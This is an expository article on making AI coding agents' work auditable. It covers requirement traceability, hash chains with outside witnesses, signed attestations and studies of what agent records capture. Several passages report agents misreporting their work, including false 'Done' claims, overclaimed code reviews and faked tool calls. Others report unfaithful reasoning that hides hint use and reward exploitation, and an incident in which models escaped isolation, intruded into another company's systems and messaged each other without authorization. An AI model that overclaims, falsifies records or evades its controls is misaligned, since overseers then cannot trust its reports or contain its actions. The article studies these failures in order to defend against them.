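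Before the split, the matrix would have had one row with every cell filled. The gaps appear only because somebody thought about which cases "never" covers. Software can find the empty cells, but a person has to notice that the design in the last row contradicts the requirement beside it.

A link from the limit to PAY-31.3 doesn't explain why the limit exists. Many teams explain such reasons in decision records, short documents that each cover one decision. Khval and colleagues kept these records for their own tool, under the headings of context, decision, rationale and consequences. In one, they chose to store their data in Git, rejected plain file copies because those don't work well with merging, and accepted that the tool would depend on Git.

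For the shop, the context would be a store of keys that grows with every payment. The decision would be to delete keys after 24 hours, and the rationale would be to save storage. The consequence would be that a phone that retries on the second day charges the customer again. If the planner had been required to record that consequence, it or the engineer would have had a good chance of noticing the conflict with PAY-31. The record has to be written when the decision is made, not inferred from the code later.

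### Links that a model recovers later

Agents rarely label their code with requirements unless someone tells them to. People don't do it reliably either, so researchers have long tried to recover missing links automatically. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this on three Java systems for which people had already established the correct links. The systems are a tourism service, a medical records system and a drone control system. Together they have 246 requirements, 526 source files and 987 true links among almost 47,000 possible pairs.

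The baseline, an older method, searches for the 20 files whose text most resembles the requirement, then asks a model whether each is linked to it. It can't find links to files the search missed, and the search alone found only 59.5% of the true links on average. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave a single agent the requirement and the entire codebase. They tried a cautious prompt and a broad one that told the model to prefer false alarms to missed links.

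They also tried two arrangements with several agents. In one, a critic looks for mistakes in the first agent's list and a third agent revises the list. In the other, one agent argues for links and another against them, each responds to the other, and a judge decides. Every method in the table used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the method finds. F2 combines them and gives more weight to recall. The percentages are averages over the three systems, and the last two columns are totals.

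| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 | Links proposed | True links found (of 987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then model | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 961 | 401 |
| Single agent, cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% | 1,173 | 473 |
| Single agent, broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% | 4,759 | 788 |
| Critic and revision, broad | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% | 2,655 | 640 |
| Debate, cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% | 1,741 | 571 |
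| Debate, broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 3,062 | 682 |

With the single agent and the broad prompt, a person would have to check 4,759 proposed links to confirm 788, and 199 true links would still be missing. The debate shortens the list by about a third but misses another 106 true links. Banerjee and colleagues consider the extra checking acceptable in many settings because it is far less work than examining every pair. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know what a change might affect, but much less so for an auditor who needs to show that nothing is missing.

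The reasons for the misses matter more to the shop than the averages. In the tourism system, one requirement is that visitors can leave feedback on a site. With the cautious prompt, the agent missed a file that contains no mention of feedback, visits or comments, and another in which only 30 of 281 lines dealt with feedback. Misleading file names and badly translated comments also caused mistakes. In the medical system, 97 of the 105 requirements that the researchers examined described only a fragment of a feature, so the words that would have identified the right file were often in a different requirement. If the shop's 24-hour limit were in a clean-up job that deletes all kinds of old records, a model asked which code implements PAY-31 could easily miss it.

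The test used one model on three fairly small systems, and newer models may do better. But a recovered link is still a later judgement about what the code appears to do. If the builder records the link while working, it can include which requirement it was given, which no later reader can see in the code. Somebody has to check that link too, because agents sometimes describe their changes inaccurately.

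*Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (Essam, Wael and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. In its pipeline, built at the automotive company CairoMotive, the agent that derives a software requirement from a system requirement immediately records the link and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later, another agent examines all the requirements together and gives the link a second score. If the two scores differ by more than 0.5, the pipeline records a conflict for a person to resolve. The pipeline stores all of this in a graph, where the points are requirements, components and tests, and the lines are the links between them.

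The second agent's method first selects about ten candidates by similarity, then has a language model judge each. The team tested it on 535 items from six car subsystems, such as emergency braking and battery management, and compared its links with ones that people had validated. Precision was 90% and recall 69%, for an F1 score (which gives the two equal weight) of 0.769. A model without the first step scored 0.669. These figures aren't comparable with those of Banerjee and colleagues, because the items here were written descriptions, not source files.

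At this recall, almost a third of the true links are missing, and under ISO 26262 the links should be complete. It is therefore hard to accept Essam and colleagues' claim that this recall meets the completeness requirements in car industry standards.

The confidence scores are more useful for deciding which links a person should check. When the pipeline kept only links scoring at least 0.7, 78% of them were correct, it found 82% of the true links, and about 23 links per subsystem needed a human check. At a threshold of 0.9, no links needed checking and 98% were correct, but the pipeline found only a third of the true ones. At 0.4, it found 90% of the true links, but two thirds of the links it proposed were wrong and 93 needed checking.

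The share of complete chains from requirement to test, on a measure that takes conflicts into account, was 34% with conflict detection on and 100% with it off. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the pipeline wasn't checking for problems. It is uncertain how reliable the detection is, because the team tuned part of it on the same ten conflicts it then used to measure success, and set the 0.5 threshold by judgement.

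### Why a passing suite can leave a requirement untested

Essam and colleagues' pipeline was least accurate at finding links between requirements and tests, with an F1 score of 0.706. Requirements and tests tend to use different words, because a requirement describes a function and a test describes a sequence of actions. Auditors need these links most, because a test suite can pass even when a test is missing, as the shop's suite did without a test for simultaneous requests.

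A common measure of the gap, which Essam and colleagues also use, is the share of requirements with at least one linked test:

coverage = requirements with at least one test ÷ all requirements

For the shop, this is 1 ÷ 1, or 100%, while PAY-31 is a single requirement. After the split it is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, with the same code and tests. The measure depends on how finely the requirements are divided, and a requirement counts as covered whether its one test is thorough or trivial.

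Agile V, which Koch and Wellbrock published in February 2026, is designed to create the link before the code exists. In their own small trial, which built a system for testing electronic hardware, one agent turned the project lead's description into seven numbered requirements, each with a measurable condition for acceptance. The lead approved them before any agent wrote code. A build agent and a test designer then worked in parallel. The test designer saw the requirements but never the code, so that its tests would check what the program should do, not just what it did. Another agent ran the tests without access to the build agent's conversation. From the second round on, the repository held the matrix linking requirements, code and tests, along with the approvals and the test report.

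The second round ended with eight requirements and 54 tests, almost seven per requirement. All of them passed after rework, which Koch and Wellbrock report as a 100% pass rate at the level of requirements. The first round's narrower suite had also scored 100%, so the figure could not show how much the tests had improved. Koch and Wellbrock did not measure how many branches of the code the tests reached, or plant faults to see whether the tests would detect them.

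The trial also can't show how much hiding the code from the test designer helped, because it included no version in which the designer could read the code. Whether AI-written tests are good evidence about AI-written code is a separate question.

Pandey's article on the Salesforce engineering blog, *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes a similar practice on a larger codebase. It starts with an agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement and then writes code and tests that agree with the misreading. The team's workflow begins with a specification that lists success criteria, assumptions and open questions. Agents turn the criteria into tests and confirm that these fail for the expected reason before writing the code. This shows that a test responds to the behaviour it is linked to, which a link in a table can't show. A compliance matrix then maps each criterion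 to its supporting code and tests, so a criterion without a test is visible even when the whole suite passes.

The workflow separates questions that an agent can answer by reading the repository, such as whether a function already exists, from questions that a person must decide. In the trial that Pandey describes, the agents were working on a tool for designing mobile apps, and they added a control that lets users disconnect a property from its data source. The only question that reached a person was whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it. The team chose to clear everything. This contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the specification, so the workflow updated the criteria and the tests before the agents continued. In the shop, the question of how long a retry must be safe also needed a person's decision, but the planner answered it without asking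 anyone.

The run ended with six commits, more than 4,500 passing tests and evidence for every success criterion. The feature was small, so most of those tests presumably already existed. A second task needed no human decisions. This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group and no count of faults that appeared after release. The compliance matrix also covers only the criteria in the specification. If the shop's planner had written "no second transaction within 24 hours" as a success criterion, the matrix would have shown it with working code and a passing test.

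## How can the record be protected, and what does a signature prove?

Session logs, trace records and compliance matrices are ordinary files, so anyone with write access can change them. After a double charge, the people with the strongest motive to alter them may also run the server that stores them.

### A chain of hashes

Most of the tools below compute the fingerprint of a file or record, called its digest, with a hash function named SHA-256. If one character of the data changes, SHA-256 gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. A hash chain applies the function to a log one record at a time:

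h_i = SHA-256(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is record number i, h_(i-1) is the hash of the record before it, and the two bars join them end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the shop's log of the payment change has three records. The hashes here are invented and shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters.

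```
e1  planner-204 reads PAY-31                      h1 = SHA-256(h0 || e1) = 4b7e...
e2  planner-204 limits stored keys to 24 hours    h2 = SHA-256(h1 || e2) = c290...
e3  builder-118 edits retry.ts                    h3 = SHA-256(h2 || e3) = 81fa...
```

An engineer who approved the change too quickly might edit e2 to read "PAY-31 limits stored keys to 24 hours". An auditor who recomputes the hash of the edited record gets, say, 17d3 instead of c290 and knows something has changed. Replacing c290 with 17d3 in the file only moves the mismatch to e3, because e3's stored hash depends on c290.

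The engineer could instead delete e2 and recompute everything after it:

```
e1  planner-204 reads PAY-31                      h1 = SHA-256(h0 || e1) = 4b7e...
e3  builder-118 edits retry.ts                    h2 = SHA-256(h1 || e3) = 5e08...
```

Every hash now matches, and the file contains no sign that it ever had a third record. Recomputing the later hashes would also hide an edit. Records can be cut off the end without recomputing any hashes.

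In *Soei*, an Intel study of coding agents' logs, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) changed one record in the middle of a real hash chain, and their software detected the change. But they did not recompute the later hashes. Their laptop wrote the whole chain of 42,398 records in under half a second, so a forger with access to the file could rebuild the chain about as fast.

### The witness

The remedy is a witness, someone outside the company's control who regularly stores the number of records in the log and the latest hash, but never sees the records themselves. If a witness stored "3 records, 81fa" on the evening of the payment change, the shortened log fails the check because it has only two records. Adding a harmless third record would restore the count but not the hash. The check still works when the log has grown to thousands of records, because the auditor can recompute the chain up to the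 third record and compare the result with 81fa.

A witness doesn't protect records made since the last deposit. If it stores the numbers once a day, anyone with access can rewrite a day's records until that day's deposit. It also can't detect an event that nobody recorded.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's open-source Python package, which chains records of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Anyone can check the chain without a key or an account. Kuan hopes to fund the work with a hosted witness service, since a vendor's own witness proves nothing to its customers. He says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

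### Signed statements

A digital signature ties a digest to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If the shop's build server signs the latest hash, the engineer can't rebuild the chain without the server's key, but the shop's administrators still can because they control the key.

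Software can check signed statements automatically only if they share a format. A common one comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. As Kainan and Hershman describe it, an in-toto statement has three parts:

- The subject is the thing the statement is about, identified by its digest.
- The predicate type is the kind of claim, such as "how this program was built".
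- The predicate is the claim itself, such as the commit, the build server and the settings.

A checker computes the digest of the file it has and compares it with the digest in the subject. This prevents the common mix-up of presenting test results for one version as results for another. The release with unidentified test results that Azarang describes would have failed this check.

A Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) holds the statement, a label for its format and the signatures. Sigstore, a free signing service, spares signers from looking after private keys. It ties a short-lived key to the signer's existing identity, such as an email login, and records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that only grows. The log provides public evidence that a statement was signed, but it doesn't show when a company has failed to sign one.

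### What the SLSA levels add

A signed account of a build is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it. SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades such systems. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025. In addition to the existing build track, it has a new source track, which covers how people write, review and manage code.

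| Level | What it requires | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the build was done | Mistakes |
| Build 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | A version control system | Losing track of versions |
| Source 2 | A lasting history, with provenance for each new version | Rewriting the history |
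| Source 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's technical rules | Skipping a required check |
| Source 4 | Agreement of two trusted people on each change | One person's harmful change |

Real attacks motivated these levels. In the SolarWinds case, according to SLSA, attackers took over the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour into every build. The build track's third level addresses this kind of tampering. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with repository access redirected funds to themselves by pushing a commit that a second reviewer could have caught.

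A signed build record would show whether the shop's customers are using the code that the engineer approved, which the commit history doesn't show. The pipeline would fall short of Source Level 4 because that engineer is the only person who reviews each change. Even at the highest SLSA levels, the payment service could charge customers twice, because SLSA doesn't assess code quality.

### Tying the sessions to the commit

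None of these formats supplies the link between session and commit that Kainan and Hershman find missing. Their own proposal, Agentic Process Evidence, is an in-toto statement with the commit as its subject and the sessions in its predicate. They don't report it in operation, and their sample records are invented. A shortened statement for the payment change might look like this:

```
subject:         commit 9c4f1e7a...
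predicate type:  agentic process, version 0.1
predicate:
  process type:  code development
  harness:       example-harness 3.5
  model:         examplelab/coder-3
  session logs:  builder-118 (sha256 e07a...), tester-119 (sha256 51c8...)
  guidelines:    payment guidelines (sha256 3b1f...)
  requirement:   PAY-31
  owner:         payments engineer
  reviewers:     payments engineer
  result:        COMPLETED
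```

A collector attached to the harness captures each session in its own log. It can subscribe to hooks, which are events that the harness emits at each prompt, tool call and reply. It can also read the harness's transcript. Alternatively, a proxy can record the traffic between the harness, the model and the tools.

The example omits the planner's log because, for code development, Kainan and Hershman count only the agent runs that edited the committed code, and the planner edited none. An auditor looking for the origin of the 24-hour limit would have to rely on the planner's session being listed as the parent in the builder's log, and that field is optional. A company adopting the design would do well to include every session whose output reached the builder.

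The collector signs after the commit is created, because Git assigns the identifier only then. It computes the SHA-256 digest of each log, adds the digests to the statement and signs the statement. Kainan and Hershman prefer to wait until the commit is on the company's main branch, because squashing or rebasing before then could leave the statement attached to a commit that no longer exists. But they also suggest a gate before merging, which would need the statement earlier. A gate before deployment avoids this conflict.

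The logs and the statement go to a registry, which stores each file under a fixed digest and doesn't let anyone overwrite it. An auditor can start from a commit and find the statement, then every log it cites. A security team that learns a tool was malicious can search in the other direction, listing the sessions that used the tool and then the commits those sessions affected.

Before letting the change through, the gate checks that:

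1. the signature belongs to an authorised signer;
2. the predicate type is the expected one;
3. the subject matches the commit, which the gate has obtained independently;
4. every cited log still has the digest given in the statement.

The gate blocks the change if the statement is missing or one of these checks fails. GitHub counts a required check as satisfied when its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so the evidence check has to report a failure when it finds nothing.

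The gate can then check the fields against the company's policy, for instance that the model is on an approved list and that the statement names a reviewer. It can't determine by comparing fields whether the code fulfils a requirement written in prose. For such questions, Kainan and Hershman suggest that a language model read the logs and issue a second signed statement with its verdict. If those logs include the planner's, a rule against adding limits that the requirement doesn't mention might catch the 24-hour limit. The paper gives no error rates for such a judge.

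### A signed conversation

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is an Internet-Draft first filed in February 2026 and renewed at the end of August. It defines a common format for recording an agent session, with entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, and an envelope for signing the record.

Agentic Process Evidence makes the commit the subject of its signed statement, while the draft treats a commit as an optional detail that refers to the state of the code at the time of the session. Kainan and Hershman's design would therefore be easier to use for an auditor who starts from a line of code. The draft has an optional part for listing the lines that each conversation produced, but as of February nobody had tried it on real sessions. The draft's strength is its log format, which Kainan and Hershman leave largely to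 each harness. The two could work together if the signed statement cited a log in the draft's format.

Agreeing on a common format is hard because coding agents record different things. An earlier working copy of the draft *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) drew on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. Cursor's logs had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, so the conversion software generated an identifier and entered the model as "unknown". A signature on the converted record covers everything in it, including the generated identifier.

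### Unaltered, complete, true and independent

A valid signature shows who produced a record but "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", according to the draft by Birkholz and colleagues. Slides for a meeting of the IETF, the internet's standards body, stated that the draft would supply cryptographic proof that "recorded = actual behavior". That claim treats a record's origin and its accuracy as one property, but each needs separate evidence.

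| Property | What supports it | How the shop's record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered: nobody has changed it since its creation | Hash chain, signature, outside witness | Someone edits the log before the collector signs it |
| Complete: nothing is missing | The witness's count, comparison with outside lists | The planner's session never reaches the collector |
| True: the events happened as recorded | Other evidence, such as a new run of the tests | The log repeats the builder's mistaken account of its work |
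| Independent: someone other than the party it describes made it | A recorder and a key outside that party's control | The engineer who directed the agents also signs for the review |

A signature protects a record only after it is signed, so Birkholz and colleagues require signing at the end of a conversation or at defined checkpoints. The signer also supplies the timestamps and could backdate them. A signer could later disown a record by falsely claiming that someone stole the key and used it. An outside log that registers each signature as it arrives makes both backdating and false claims of theft much harder.

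Completeness is harder to establish, because a session that bypasses the collector leaves no gap in the numbering. An auditor needs to check the record against other sources, such as the repository, where some commits may have no statement, and the model supplier's bill, which should roughly match the usage in the logs.

These checks do little to establish whether a log is true. In Kainan and Hershman's sample log, an agent writes a file of code that limits how often customers can send requests, but the digest the harness then records for it is that of an empty file. The digest is presumably a placeholder, but a real log with the same flaw would pass all four of the gate's checks, because none of them compares the log with the code in the commit.

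### Why the recorder should be outside the agent's reach

Birkholz and colleagues point out that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Even without bad intent, an agent told to clear out old files could delete the transcript if the harness keeps it in the project folder.

Kainan and Hershman therefore put the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them. The collector is harder to separate from the agent. Hooks run in the harness, on the same machine as the agent's shell, so an agent with enough permissions could switch them off. A proxy on another machine is safer, but it won't record what a script started by the agent does on the agent's machine. Halo-record runs inside the agent's program, so users have to keep the log file away from the agent's tools themselves. It can also accept records from a gateway.

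An incident in July 2026 shows why a separate server may not be enough. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged unauthorized messages through an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's storage system for software packages. The samples in the JFrog paper store session logs in Artifactory. Kainan and Hershman mention no altered logs, but the agents did write to a shared store in a way nobody had intended. A log store on the company's network is safe only if the agents' credentials don't allow them to write to it.

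The same review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A recorder that copies the model's text could log such a call as real, whereas a recorder at the tool logs only the calls that reach it. Kuan told Help Net Security that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days, and that Hugging Face could recover only some of the agent's logs.

Even when the recorder is kept away from the agent, the company's administrators can still change it, and the company has its own interest in what an auditor finds. That is why the latest hash goes to someone outside the company.

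### Secrets, personal data and digests

A thorough recorder also picks up passwords, customers' names and anything else that passes through the agent's tools. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of 45 real sessions. If the builder looks up a failed payment to reproduce a fault, the customer's details end up in the log. Birkholz and colleagues add that an agent's written reasoning may contain guesses about a person's health or politics. Some model suppliers encrypt that reasoning, so an auditor can read it only with the supplier's help.

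Data-protection law favours keeping as little data as possible for as short a time as possible, while rules on audit logs favour keeping more for longer. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to keep audit logs for 12 months. The industry body that publishes the standard also has guidance on AI, which recommends logging prompts and reasoning "where possible". Birkholz and colleagues suggest keeping agent records for at least 12 months.

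One approach is to remove sensitive material before storing anything. Khan and Kumar K S built a filter that leaves out messages, prompts, reasoning, command text and tool output. It is also designed to replace anything that resembles a credential with a placeholder. The remaining record lists events, such as a successful edit or a test run after it. Halo-record keeps a digest of each value and a redacted summary. It redacts by matching common patterns, so it can miss a secret in an unusual format.

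If the ledger stores only digests, a thief who steals it gets no readable conversation, and if the full log turns up later, anyone can confirm that it is the original. The shop can also delete a session log that contains a customer's data, and every hash in the chain will still match because the records contain the log's digest instead of its text. Removing an entry from a signed conversation, however, invalidates the signature. A companion IETF draft would put such conversations in a container with rules for redaction, so that a company could remove an entry with personal data and keep the rest, but somebody would have to sign the shortened version.

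Digests don't hide short or predictable values. The first digits of a card number identify the bank and the last is a check digit, so a thief who knows the bank needs at most about a billion guesses to find the number behind a plain digest, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes. The usual defence is a salt, a secret random value that the software adds before hashing. Khan and Kumar K S salt file names, but their prototype hashes only a file's location, not its content, so the ledger shows which file an agent edited but not which version the edit produced.

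If the shop deletes the planner's log, the larger loss is the explanation. A digest can prove that a particular log existed, but nobody can learn from it why the planner chose 24 hours. Kainan and Hershman's statement would still record the model, the requirement and the reviewer's name. It also has room for a short summary of the work, but no field for design decisions.

If the shop deletes its full logs after six months, they will be gone when the auditor arrives a year after the change. A sensible compromise is to restrict access to the full logs and delete them on schedule, but first write the few decisions that matter into a decision record and include the record's digest in the signed statement. A sentence explaining that the planner limited the keys to save storage contains no secrets, so the shop can keep it for as long as the code is in use.

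## How much of the work do today's records capture?

Protecting a record helps only if it contains the evidence an auditor needs. Two studies from 2026 measured how often records do. Khan and Kumar K S examined one engineer's session logs, and Azarang looked at what software platforms and public projects record about a release.

### Checks in 45 real sessions

Khan and Kumar K S analysed all 45 agent sessions stored on Khan's workstation between April and October 2026, which contained 20,577 tool calls. The agent was GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor, and the work ranged from scripts for testing new chips to web portals and documentation. They split each session into episodes, which run from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of the 2,336 episodes.

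An episode counted as verified if the agent ran some check after its last successful edit to the code. Khan and Kumar K S call such a check a proof. It could be compiling the code, running a test suite, running the changed script, loading the changed module to see whether it starts, sending a request to a local copy of the service, or opening the page in a browser. Earlier checks didn't count because they examined an older version of the code.

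A program sorted the episodes by fixed rules, and Khan audited samples by hand. The first set of rules labelled 42.1% of the episodes unverified, but in a random sample of 30 of these, only 20 really lacked a check. The rules had missed build commands and scripts with names like "tmp_test", for example. After three revisions the share was 25.1%, or 224 episodes, and 25 of the 30 in a new sample were correct. Of 30 episodes labelled verified, 29 were correct. Khan and Kumar K S then corrected the result for both kinds of error:

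0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

The first product removes episodes that the rules misclassified as unverified, and the second adds those misclassified as verified. The resulting estimate is that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

The agent's to-do lists were less reliable. Copilot can keep a list of tasks and mark each one as completed. Khan and Kumar K S found 322 completed tasks for which the agent had edited files. For 186 of them (57.8%), it had run no check between editing the files and marking the task as completed. They didn't correct this figure for the program's errors, and it also counts a task as unchecked if the agent finished several tasks and then tested them together.

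Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the 3,697 checks. In 40.3% of the checks, the agent ran the file it had changed, and in another 20.5% it looked at a page in the browser. These are sensible ways to find mistakes, but they leave no named test that an auditor could link to a requirement and run again.

The program recorded that a check had run, but not whether it passed. An agent that ran the tests, saw them fail and stopped would have counted as verified, so the share of episodes with evidence of working code was probably lower than the share counted as verified. But Khan may have tested some of the code by hand, which the logs wouldn't show. The sample is one engineer using one product, and that engineer also wrote the sorting rules and did the audits. Khan and Kumar K S call the study a pilot and don't offer its rates as estimates for other teams.

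### Work that spans several sessions

In a multi-agent pipeline, one session often uses what another produced. Khan and Kumar K S found 292 cases in which a session read a file that a different session had last written. These cases linked 24 pairs of sessions. One simple way to detect these hand-offs is to assume that a session continues another's work if it starts within ten minutes of the other's end. This rule flagged seven pairs, six of them correctly, so it missed 18 of the 24.

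The median time between one session writing a file and another reading it was much longer, at 8.8 days. If the shop's planner wrote its plan for PAY-31 on a Monday and the builder started on Thursday, a timing rule would treat the two sessions as unrelated, and an auditor could not trace the 24-hour limit from the code back to its origin. The study's own links are also uncertain, because the prototype identifies files only by location and could produce a false link if someone replaced a file between the write and the read.

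Monitoring tools can also lose data from long sessions by loading only recent history. In the sample, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and the longest spanned about 43 days. A tool that reloaded only the first 2 MiB of each transcript after a restart would miss 48.1% of all the data, although only six sessions had transcripts larger than that.

Some records include edits that never happened. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded, so a tool that logs requests without waiting for the result would record a failed edit as made about once in every 90 requests.

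### Which configuration ran?

An auditor with the complete log still needs to know which agent produced it. An AI system's behaviour depends on its source code and its run configuration: the model version, instructions, tools, retrieved material and settings. Any part of the configuration can change while the source code stays the same.

Suppose the shop's planner runs under the label "planner, version 12", which points to a file of instructions in cloud storage. Somebody adds the line "save storage wherever possible" to the file. The label is still version 12, so sessions from before and after the change appear to have the same configuration. A digest of the instructions would differ between them, but it wouldn't show what had changed, so the shop would also have to keep a copy of each version of the file.

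Azarang looked for such digests in the documentation of 47 platforms. Twenty of them build and release software, such as GitHub Actions and Jenkins. The other 27 serve AI models or run agents, such as Amazon Bedrock and LangSmith. Azarang graded each kind of record as present by default, available as an option, or absent. These are the numbers of platforms that create each record by default:

| Record | Build platforms (of 20) | Model and agent platforms (of 27) |
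|---|---|---|
| Digest of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Approval, with the approver's name and the time | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of the build, model or agent | 0 | 11 |
| Version label for the run configuration | 0 | 16 |
| Digest of the whole run configuration | 0 | 0 |

Approvals are the most common default record on build platforms, though an approver's name doesn't show what that person examined. No platform creates a digest of the whole run configuration by default. Ollama, a program for running models locally, comes close with a digest that covers the model's weights, prompt template, system prompt and parameters, but not the server settings.

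Sixteen agent platforms give each configuration a version label, and some state that a version can never change, which can be misleading. Revisions in Google's Vertex AI are permanent, but some of their fields contain file addresses rather than the files' contents. On Vercel, a team-wide routing rule can change which model answers requests while the deployment keeps its identifier. Azarang also cites a study of the largest public model registry, in which 40.87% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

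Even a company that computes its own digest can't hash the weights of a model that runs on a supplier's servers, so the digest would contain only the supplier's name for that model. Another study that Azarang cites found that none of nine model providers and seven hosting services published information that would let an outsider check which model it was serving.

The survey shows what vendors document, which may differ from what their platforms do. It may overcount records, since vendors sometimes describe more than they deliver. Azarang used Anthropic's Claude to grade every platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades. Only 78 of the 108 main grades for the agent platforms matched, and the disagreements were mostly about approvals and provenance. Neither round found a platform with a default digest of the run configuration.

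### Attestations that outsiders can't check

Azarang's second study compared what public projects promise about their releases with what they publish. It covered 30 GitHub repositories, 15 chosen because they had adopted tools for signed attestations and 15 because they were popular and active. A project's workflow files, which contain the build platform's instructions, show what its maintainers intend. The release page shows whether each file has a digest and whether a matching attestation exists.

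All 15 adopters promised an attestation tied to a digest. The results were:

- Five kept the promise for an outsider to see, with digests and matching attestations.
- Two published files with digests, but Azarang found no attestations for them.
- Seven uploaded no built files to the release page, only source code, so there was nothing to compare.
- One more could not be graded.

The seven source-only projects publish their finished packages on separate registries, which Azarang did not search. The attestations may well be there, but an auditor who starts from the release page has no link to follow. Five of the seven adopters that could be checked kept their promise, which is fairly reassuring about their diligence, but an outsider starting from the release page can confirm only a third of the 15.

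Azarang set the rule about source-only releases after the grading, when an outside reviewer had questioned the results. The rule changed nine grades across both groups to "undetermined". The count of five successes doesn't depend on the rule, because both rounds of grading had already identified the same five.

None of the 30 projects declared the strictest arrangement on Azarang's scale, in which the approval refers to the digest of the version that passed the checks. The shop would need this arrangement to show which version its engineer approved. The sample provides little evidence about agents' work, because the attestations describe released files and not the sessions that produced the code.

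### Can an agent's own report fill the gaps?

An agent normally ends its run with a short report of what it did. A busy engineer may read only this report, and in a pipeline it can become part of the next agent's input. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with their session records. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

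Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that an agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though much of the work was real. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update never received the changes. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version. The 339 claims include only mistakes that a user noticed, so subtler errors may be underrepresented.

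Clearing up such a claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user. It also took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with a median of 5.6 minutes.

The shop's reviewer agent raises a different question, which is whether it read the code at all. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files were short enough to fit in each model's context window. The test was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened.

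Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In those runs, the agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the final reports, didn't mention the unopened files in 27.5%, and disclosed them in 19.6%. Each task contained one or more planted faults. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these faults, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

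In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and directs. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews but did not improve the reporting. When a review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports failed to disclose this, depending on the model. One reason may be that the main agent does not check its subagents' accounts of what they did. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's own documentation, according to which its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

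These rates come from five tasks that Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Another model judged whether each report was misleading. The models tested are also no longer the latest. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a newer test by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, and models from several other companies at more than 10%. That is encouraging, but Gray Swan measured cheating, and a model can misreport its work without having cheated.

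An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the records of their work. All nine reports that contradicted the record claimed completion, while none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted it. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense if training rewards models for appearing to finish, which Smyth and colleagues suggest as a possible cause.

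### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning is often not faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what led to the answer. So even if the session log includes this reasoning, an auditor may not learn from it why the planner chose 24 hours.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note pointing to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a well-known 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint. The models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. They also exploited flaws in how their work was scored without mentioning this in their written reasoning, although nobody had trained them against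 a monitor that read it.

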